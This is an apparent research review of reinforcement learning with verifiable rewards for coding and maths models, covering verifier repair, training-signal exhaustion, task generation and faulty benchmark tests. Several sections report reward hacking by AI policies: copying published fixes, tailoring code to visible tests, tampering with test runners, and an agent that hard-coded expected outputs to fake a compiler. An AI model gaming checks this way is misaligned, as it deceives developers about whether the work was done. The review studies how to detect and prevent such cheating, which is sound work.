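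The strengths and weaknesses of tests, model judges and experts have common causes. A test scores only the behaviour it checks, so a confident explanation doesn't affect the score, but neither does good design. A model judge reads the whole patch, so it can take design into account, but the policy also has many more ways to influence the score. An expert can notice a new trick and stop falling for it, but can't score enough attempts. A single training run of a small model in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) involved 40,960 attempts. At ten minutes each, one expert would need more than three years of full-time work to score them.

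The team doesn't expect anyone to build a perfect verifier. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem matters less here because a developer can require the policy to supply a proof along with its code, and checking a proof is feasible. Unstated wishes are a more serious obstacle, since no proof can cover a requirement nobody has expressed.

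The team describes training as a cycle. At first the verifier tells good attempts from bad ones, and the policy improves. Eventually the policy either learns to earn the reward without doing the work, or does so well that the rewards no longer distinguish its attempts. The developers then repair the verifier, perhaps by closing a loophole in the tests or by having a judge click through a web page where it previously only read the code. The policy trains against the new verifier until that one fails too. In the team's own coding runs, a cheating monitor updated this way kept successful cheating rare.

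This position accepts the exhaustion argument's premise that any fixed set of tests, or any fixed judge, will stop being useful. It rejects the conclusion, which follows only if developers also can't build the next verifier in time or at a reasonable cost. On this view, Karpathy's estimate that training against a model judge works for 10 or 20 steps is an estimate of how often the judge needs repair. At 20 steps per judge, a run of 1,000 steps would need 50 judges, which is practical only if AI systems do most of the repairs.

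### Where a better verifier gets its information

A repair has to add something that the old verifier lacked. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the old verifier's own record can't provide it. Suppose the shop's test accepts both the proper fix and the special case for 31 March. The training log contains the task, the patches and a reward of 1 for each patch. A second shop whose owner wanted only March corrected would have an identical log, so the log can't show which accepted patches are wrong. The paper also proves that no correction based on the log alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking good outputs. It proposes auditing some accepted outputs to check whether they are correct, and in its experiments this reduced accepted errors while correct answers increased.

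The proof covers every possible division of accepted outputs into good and bad, including divisions that contradict the bug report. A model that can interpret the words "the monthly report leaves out orders" can rule out most of those. The proof shows that a verifier can't improve by studying only its own verdicts. The new information it needs can come from sources such as the task description, running the code, or a person, so the result doesn't show that auditors must be human.

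Lu and colleagues show that when task descriptions are clear, a model can repair faulty tests while a policy trains on them. Their system accepted a repair only if the repaired tests blocked the policy's cheat and still passed a solution known or believed to be good. Cheating almost disappeared, and the policy honestly solved more than twice as many unfamiliar tasks within eight attempts as a policy trained without repairs. Where a task had too few tests, the model wrote new inputs and a stored reference solution supplied the correct outputs. Nobody labelled anything during training. But the researchers kept the task descriptions fixed, and they note that vague ones may still need human review.

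Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rebuilt a verifier several times for mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose, which no conventional program can check. They could not rely on checking being easier from the start, since their models often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The process went as follows:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier to write a critique and predict the score.
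2. The verifier could predict the right score while inventing faults. Mathematicians therefore scored critiques too, and the team trained a second model to judge whether the alleged faults were real.
3. The verifier's scores became the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, it produced proofs whose faults the verifier could miss in one reading.
4. The team generated many critiques of each new proof and used the second model to confirm the faults they alleged. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or full marks if no critique found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.
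5. The new scores became training data for the next verifier.

In the last two rounds, automated scores entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores. The team checked the automated scores and found that they agreed well with expert judgement. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition.

Extra computing can add information here because a model that usually misses a fault may sometimes find it. If one reading catches a fault 20% of the time, eight independent readings will catch it at least once 83% of the time, and the next verifier can learn to catch it in a single reading. If the model never recognises that kind of fault, more readings don't help. Mathematicians also largely agree on what a valid proof is, so the standard the experts set at the start remained usable. Programmers agree less about good design, and a structure that is sensible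 for a small shop may be a poor one after the shop expands.

The Qwen team used both AI and people to make its repairs. An AI reviewer searched training records for new ways of cheating, but the team tested its judge of task quality against human annotations and took feedback from working engineers' replies. The team's open problems include telling a fix for the underlying cause from a workaround that passes the same tests, and judging the polish that users notice at once in a web page. The exhaustion argument is mainly about these qualities.

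The case for replacing verifiers is therefore strongest when the aim is to catch cheating or bugs that a clear description rules out. For preferences that nobody has written down, this approach still depends on human judgements, though perhaps far fewer than RLHF used. Losing routine human code review would hurt it if developers had no other affordable way to learn that their standard had become wrong.

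### The questions that divide the three views

The disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can help answer:

1. Do checkable tasks stop teaching as models improve? The exhaustion argument needs the supply of useful tasks to shrink, while optimists about checking expect models to write harder ones as fast as they master the old.
2. What do tests miss? More tests can catch wrong behaviour on untried inputs, but they do little about code that works and is hard to change.
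3. Can a judge score system design and visual design closely enough to guide training? If it can't, replacing one judge with another won't help with these qualities.
4. What does a policy learn from another model's verdicts? It might gain knowledge that it lacked, or it might only pick up the reviewer's blind spots, especially when both are the same model.
5. How much reviewer error can training tolerate? The answer determines how often developers have to repair a verifier, and whether they can afford to.
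6. What human signal remains when AI systems both write and review the code? Optimists about checking need little of it. The Qwen team's approach needs enough to show when a verifier no longer reflects what people want.

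## Whether checkable tasks stop teaching as models improve

Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all pass or all fail produces no update. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of eight is silent in this way is

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

| Pass rate | Silent groups of 8 | Silent groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 3% |
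| 95% or 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% |

A larger group is more likely to contain both passes and failures, but it also uses more attempts. At a 99% pass rate, 1,600 attempts yield about 15 of these mixed groups whether a developer splits them into groups of eight or sixteen.

The formula treats mastered and hopeless tasks alike, but a hopeless task may require exactly the skill that the policy lacks.

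Groups of attempts that all earn the same reward, and so give no training signal, are common even in small models. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% to 45% of groups were like this when models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on maths problems. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all eight attempts failed in about 25% of groups and all eight passed in about 15%. As a model improves, success on every attempt becomes the main reason groups give no signal. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, rewards varied widely within groups at the start of training, but by the end many groups had rewards clustered near the maximum.

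He, Sun and colleagues also compared 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size. The share of silent groups in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Their fitted line predicts a final accuracy of 45.5% for runs that start with 20% silent groups and 33.6% for runs that start with 60%. Model size explains some of this correlation, since larger models generally had fewer silent groups and would probably have scored higher anyway. The correlation is good evidence that a developer can spot a badly matched set of tasks early, but weaker evidence of how much silent groups themselves reduce accuracy.

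### Reusing mastered tasks

The usual response is to discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail. On a 7-billion-parameter model, He, Sun and colleagues found that this raised maths accuracy from 65.0% to 67.1%, but wasted more than a third of the attempts. *DAPO*'s method of sampling until every group in the batch is mixed raised accuracy to 68.3%, but required 1.8 times as much generation. The amount of generation required increases as mixed groups become rarer.

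Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tried to get more out of mastered tasks instead. They kept about 4,300 maths problems that a model had solved in all eight of its attempts, trained on those alone, and tested changes at four points in the process. They altered the problems, the way the policy sampled its attempts, the rewards, or the advantages computed from the rewards. These are average scores across eight benchmarks for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

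| Training on mastered problems | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Problems: add irrelevant information | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Problems: rephrase | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Sampling: more randomness | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Sampling: add deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Reward: add a reward model's score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Reward: add a judge's score for reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
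| Reward: add a judge's score for variety | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Advantage: add three imaginary zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Ordinary GRPO gained three points on the larger model, even though the data should have contained no signal. Many of these "mastered" problems probably still produced occasional failures, because a policy with a 95% pass rate gets eight out of eight about two-thirds of the time.

Prompting the policy for wrong solutions worked best on both models. In each group of eight attempts, two came from a prompt that told the policy to solve the problem incorrectly. The six correct attempts then get an advantage of +0.58 each, and the two wrong ones get −1.73 each. In the earlier sales report example, a developer whose policy always fixes the bug could prompt it for a plausible bad fix and train it to make such fixes less likely.

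The wrong solutions have to be wrong throughout, not just in the final answer. When Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in correct solutions, the larger model's average fell to 33.4, below where it started. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on these solutions probably punished the model for sound reasoning.

The imaginary zeros are the most disputed remedy. They count toward the group's mean and spread, so eight correct attempts all score above average and training makes all of them more likely. Yang and colleagues tried five versions on the 4-billion-parameter model, and each did worse than ordinary GRPO. He, Sun and colleagues used a similar method, with imaginary rewards for both all-passing and all-failing groups, and reported gains of four to six points at every model size. They trained on problems of middling difficulty and added imaginary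 rewards only when the share of groups giving no signal rose above a threshold, which may explain the difference. But raising eight correct attempts by the same amount gives the policy no information about which of them is better, so the method probably won't keep working for long.

Yang and colleagues also let the pool of mastered problems grow during training. By step 80, the policy had mastered another 443 problems, and its accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, had risen from 22% to 33%. So mastered problems can still be useful for training. But on a third model, from another family, the gain over ordinary GRPO was under one point, and learning to avoid mistakes on problems a policy can already solve is unlikely to replace harder problems indefinitely.

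### Getting a first success on hopeless tasks

A policy that never succeeds needs help to produce its first success. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two worked examples into half of the training prompts at first, then steadily reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that models have seldom seen. A model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to write valid Q but solved only 5.0% of test problems. Adding the fading examples during training raised this to 26.3%, even though the test prompts contained no examples. With a different training algorithm, however, the method lowered scores on two of five puzzle types.

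In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find ten problems that a model rarely solved and ten just out of its reach. They trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to only those twenty, then ran GRPO on a wider set, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

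In both cases the new information came from worked examples or a teacher, not from the reward. Such help is easy to provide when someone already knows how to solve the task. At the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, developers need tasks slightly harder than those the policy can already solve.

### Making new tasks

A developer can also have a model write programs that produce tasks. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write eight small Python programs for each of about 100 keywords, such as "topological sort" and "time scheduling". Every program had to generate random problems at a chosen difficulty, phrase them as questions, and check answers.

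In one of these environments, the policy gets a grid of numbers and has to find the cheapest path from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always stepping to the lower-valued neighbour gives a total of 25, while the best path, down the left side and along the bottom, gives 24. The checker computes the minimum with a short standard algorithm and compares it with the policy's answer. Raising the difficulty by one adds a row and a column, so the program can produce as many problems as needed without further calls to a language model.

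A model judge then reviewed each program and sent faulty ones back for revision. Next, a language model attempted problems at five difficulty levels, and the researchers discarded any environment whose problems didn't get reliably harder from level to level. This removed trivial and impossible tasks, the two kinds that produce groups with no training signal. The researchers kept 418 of roughly 800 programs.

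The researchers generated about 16,000 problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. A model had produced some of the keywords after being shown examples of those same tasks, so gains in mathematics are better evidence that the skill carried over. The trained model's score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on school-level word problems and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. On a much harder version of Big-Bench, it rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, barely above the 13.1% it would get by always giving the most common answer.

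Variety, not the number of problems, limits the supply of such tasks. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, 400 environments with 40 problems each gave 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, while 25 environments with 640 problems each gave 71.2%. Adding environments did not always help, since 100 did slightly worse than 25.

Reliable checking matters too. When a language model wrote the reference answers by reasoning in prose, the trained policy reached only 68.8%, compared with about 75% when code was run to produce or check the answers. Even a large supply of tasks can contain many that look unsolvable only because their tests are faulty.

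Difficulty is the more serious limit for strong models. A model that can run Python could write the checker's algorithm and solve grids of any size, so it would soon learn nothing from larger grids. The environments that stay useful are those that neither a standard algorithm nor a quick guess can solve, and these take more skill to design. The prices Barber and Denain heard suggest that AI companies still pay people for that skill. Puzzle generators have made easy and moderately hard tasks almost free to produce, but nobody has shown that they can do the same for realistic software projects that take an expert a week.

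### New abilities or more reliable ones

New tasks are of limited use if RLVR can only make a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time. Training would then stop helping once the model solved all of those tasks consistently.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for such a limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a problem's pass rate is p, the model has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at a large k shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

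Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Averaged over both problems, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training changes those rates to 90% and zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. To check whether the base models were guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes and mostly found valid solutions. They concluded that the RLVR of the time drew on reasoning the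 base model already had, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions could add new reasoning.

By late 2026 the evidence was more mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most often found the same narrowing, but not always. After training on maths alone, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a planning puzzle rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark. So whether RLVR causes narrowing depends on the model, the training data and the test.

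They also sorted solutions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, against the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at that question. On one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. Training may not have introduced the faster search, since 16 attempts could easily miss a strategy the base model uses 1% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a shift in how often a model picks its existing strategies is enough to produce both the narrowing and the widening.

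That shift can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write a solution and replaced its next token only where the trained model's top choice differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on AIME problems. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The combined model also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model. Evidently, the base model already had most of the skill, and training had removed some useful variety.

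*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RLVR builds new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a task takes twenty steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of finishing the task even once in 256 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds on 36% of single attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now finishes the task often enough to get a strong training signal.

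Whether that counts as a new ability matters less to the question of exhaustion than whether one round of training brings new tasks within reach for the next. On long tasks, it plausibly does. The loss of variety is more worrying. If training suppresses a rare strategy, the model will no longer try it and be rewarded, so a task it used to solve occasionally can become one it never solves. Results from Cai and colleagues suggest that a little outside help can repair this, at least in small models.

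### What the scaling curves show

Another way to look for exhaustion is to plot performance against the computing spent on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on this and found an S-shaped curve:

performance = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

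The midpoint is the amount of computing that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If performance starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, it reaches 40% at 10,000 GPU-hours. The next four doublings of computing add 6.7, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1 percentage points.

Others report a straight line on the same kind of plot, with each doubling adding about the same amount. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this for 54 models trained on maths problems, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) does so for a commercial model. Meta's plots show pass@1 and pass@16 rising together on the training tasks, and accuracy rising on tasks outside the training set. That is encouraging, but sixteen attempts are too few to reveal the losses Yue and colleagues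 saw at a hundred or more.

The middle of an S-curve looks straight, so the two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code flattened out as the S-curve predicted. The first 200 steps were not enough to tell which run was about to slow down.

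A ceiling of this kind is specific to the model, the training method, and the set of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that in the study by Khatri and colleagues a larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. Even if every run levels off, the field can keep improving as long as developers keep supplying better starting models and new tasks. The curves support the claim that a fixed set of tasks runs out of useful signal, but they can't show whether developers will run out of new tasks.

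### The record to December 2026

Overall progress has not slowed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

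In mathematics, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). In November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which sets how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Part of that result is also formalised in Lean.

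These results count against any version of the exhaustion argument that implies models should already have stalled on checkable tasks. They also show that mathematics is not about to run out of hard problems with reliable checks. The difficulty with such problems is getting a first success. But a machine-checked proof doesn't show how the model that produced it learned. The local smoothing proof was formalized in Lean the day after the models found it, so Lean confirmed the result but may not have supplied any training reward.

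The same goes for time horizons, because several things improved at once. Meta credits its model's progress to reinforcement learning, to letting several agents work on a problem in parallel, and to a new pretraining method that needed less than a tenth of the compute to match its previous model. Time horizons could keep doubling for a while even if models were learning less from each checkable task, if the other gains were large enough or companies kept spending more on reinforcement learning. To isolate the training signal, a developer would have to compare two runs with the same starting model and the same compute, one on a fixed set of tasks and one on tasks that get harder as the model improves. The closest published experiments use models far smaller than the ones METR tests.

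METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and its 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. But METR reports improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, which is some evidence that models are not improving only at checkable skills.

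## What software tests reward and what they miss

A task keeps changing a coding model as long as some of the model's attempts pass and others fail, even if the tests pass the wrong attempts. How much the model learns from its tasks therefore depends on how often the tests give wrong results, and on whether developers can fix them before the model learns to exploit the errors.

### Where test suites go wrong

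Developers who write tests for a pull request want to check one particular fix, not to separate every good solution from every bad one. A reward built on such tests can go wrong in four ways:

- The tests cover too few cases, so an incomplete fix passes.
- The instructions leave out something the tests require, so a policy can follow them exactly and still fail.
- The tests accept only one implementation, so other correct solutions fail.
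- The policy passes by illegitimate means, such as copying the developers' published fix.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 wrong patches by AI agents that passed the test for a task in Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django hands a database password to another program, using a setting that has to be text. Django's developers converted the password to text first, but the 25 patches handed it over unchanged. The test did not expose the error because it tried only the password "secret", which is already text. The patches would fail with a password stored as the number 12345.

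A correct patch can fail the tests, as in a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task asked for Pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests load by name. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out, the task description never mentions that function. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but names its functions differently makes the tests crash before they check any behaviour.

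Some mismatches between instructions and tests are cruder. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's paper, describes a task whose entire instruction is "do-while loop", although its tests also check an unrelated operator. Another task refers the reader to a private Slack channel, and a third has tests that pass only if the output reproduces the developers' spelling mistake.

### How many tasks are faulty

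SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after three software engineers independently screened each one. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests enforced one implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked functions that the description didn't mention in 18.8%. The rate for the full set is probably lower because OpenAI picked tasks that models struggled with, but even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty.

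OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the true figure could be higher.

By then the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed some of the broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the task description did not ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the option from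 Django's release notes. Training on such a task would reward a model for knowing the project's history.

Yu and colleagues measured the opposite error, bad patches that pass. They wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, about 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. They read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

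### Filtering tasks with a model judge

The Qwen team tried to remove faulty tasks before training. Its quality judge is a language model that can explore a task's repository, run commands and read the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests match them. The team compared these verdicts with those of human annotators. In the three versions below, the judge was a Qwen-Max model that decided by majority vote over three runs:

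| What the judge saw | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Tests match instructions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The task and worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The task, examples and developers' fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Precision is the share of the judge's "clear" or "matching" verdicts that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' "clear" or "matching" verdicts that the judge agreed with. In the last version, the judge never approved unclear instructions, but in about a quarter of the tasks where it said the tests matched, they didn't. Judging whether tests match is harder because the judge has to work out what behaviour they check.

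Showing the judge the developers' fix helped it recognise more good tasks but also made it approve slightly more bad ones, perhaps because a test tied to one fix looks more reasonable beside that fix. However, judging from the percentages, the annotated set seems to have contained only 47 tasks with matching tests, so the results with and without the fix differ by a handful of tasks.

The team also sorted tasks by how often a Qwen model solved them. The tasks it never solved were faulty much more often than the rest, while those it usually solved were mostly sound. The engineers' audit of SWE-bench Verified supports this finding. Groups in which every attempt fails therefore don't reliably show what a policy still has to learn. Some of those tasks need a skill that the policy lacks, but others need a function name that nobody could guess, and more attempts or a stronger teacher would not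 help with those.

A model trained on the filtered tasks scored higher than one trained without the filter on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Faults in these benchmarks affected both models, so they probably don't explain the difference. This suggests that a judge can improve a training set even when a quarter of its approvals on one criterion are wrong.

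### Passing by shortcut

Filtering doesn't prevent cheating, because a policy can cheat on a good task. Tests examine the finished code, so they can't distinguish a fix the policy worked out from one it copied.

Before training, the Qwen team deleted later changes from each repository's history and cut off the internet where a task didn't need it, but an automated review of its model's attempts still found plenty of suspicious behaviour. The 4.3% of attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts that tailored code to the visible tests passed 51.6% of the time, and those that interfered with the machinery for running tests passed 41.5% of the time.

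These are correlations, and a policy may be more likely to tamper with tests when a task is hard. Still, GRPO reinforces attempts that score higher than others at the same task. If copying scores higher more often than debugging does, training will make copying more common.

The team therefore trained a model with a behaviour monitor, which works roughly like this:

1. The training system records each attempt's commands, network use, edits and the files it opened.
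2. The monitor compares the record with a list of known shortcuts. If it finds a match, the system penalises the attempt, even if the tests passed.
3. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts, chiefly those that passed or triggered the monitor.
4. The team adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list, and training continues.

The results below are averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

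| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at total passes would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. On SWE-bench Verified, that model passed 77.8% of the time, but more than half of its passes involved a shortcut.

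The unmonitored pass rate stayed high because it counts honest and dishonest passes alike. Suppose that early in training, 60 of 100 attempts pass honestly and 5 pass by a shortcut. Later, 35 pass honestly and 33 by a shortcut. The pass rate rises from 65% to 68%, while honest passes fall by almost half. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, so the reward does not favor honest passes. In the team's unmonitored run, performance without shortcuts dropped sharply late in training. Some of this drop may reflect a change in behavior more than a loss of skill, since a model that copies a fix might have been able to write it.

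The monitor also determined which passes counted as clean. Any shortcut that neither the monitor nor the AI reviewer detected would appear in the table as honest work, so 0.56% is a lower limit. The rise in clean passes is harder to dismiss, but it may also include some undetected cheating.

New shortcuts appear during training partly because a more capable agent is better at searching for information and working out how the tests will run. They also appear because training involves so many attempts. A policy that tries a trick once in 5,000 attempts will use it about eight times in a run of 40,960, like the one by Lu and colleagues. When the trick produces the only pass in a group of eight attempts, it receives an advantage of +2.65, so even a very rare habit can spread. Blocking one shortcut also leaves the policy to find the next best one.

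### Large programs that pass small tests

For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents using models from several companies to build 30 programs, ranging from a small tool that reads data files to an operating system. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers hid a second set of tests that combined features, as real users would. A database might have to filter, group and join tables in a single query. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a correct program should have passed both sets.

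Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but they scored much lower on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs also failed badly. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

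Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which stretches the term. Most of it came from features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information about the tables. An agent can produce such a program without deception, since the tests rewarded separate parts and gave it little reason to design them to work together.

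Deliberate cheating was rare but could be extreme. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead stored the expected results for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the fake because of its higher visible score. The researchers were not training the models, so choosing between candidate programs by test score was enough to favor the fake.

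Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models by comparing different models, while the Qwen team watched one model change as it trained against its tests. These findings are compatible, because a model can start out better at building sound programs and still learn to cheat if training rewards cheating.

### A strict checker and a weak specification

Ordinary tests try only some inputs, so one remedy is a checker that covers all of them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that Dafny's proof checker would accept. A proved program received a reward of 1, and one that only compiled received 0.1. Average reward on held-out tasks increased from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 while reward on the training tasks rose to 0.752.

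Tan read the model's answers to five held-out tasks and found that it was exploiting weak specifications. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0 without attempting the intended calculation. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. The reward system gave no credit to programs that changed the specification or switched off the checker, but these programs did neither. They met their specifications, so the checker was right to accept them. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from such tricks.

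To get better specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. Training on these produced a held-out reward that peaked at only 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The two runs aren't directly comparable because the filtered tasks were harder, but it is plausible, as Tan argues, that removing exploitable tasks made the rewards more faithful and also left more groups in which every attempt failed.

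Counts of available tasks can therefore overstate how much useful training signal remains. Some tasks produce mixed results only because a few attempts have found the loophole. Tan got better results with a larger model that could read the checker's error messages and try up to four times. It solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks. Several things changed at once, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the error messages.

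### Whether better tests are enough

Better tests help most when the description specifies what the program should do and the old tests didn't check it. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents extra visible tests that combined features. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no reason to, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

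This experiment probably understates the value of extra tests for training, because Zhao and colleagues measured only what fixed models did with them. A test that the policy can't yet pass still prevents a broken program from getting full marks. If other attempts get closer to passing, the test can also help improve the policy over many training steps.

Stronger tests can introduce errors. To strengthen SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests that exercised more of the relevant code. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed those tests, and more tests to catch the patches. The researchers also had it look for tests that were too closely tied to the developers' fix and make them more general. They then read the results for all 500 tasks, still found such tests in 53, and revised or removed them by hand.

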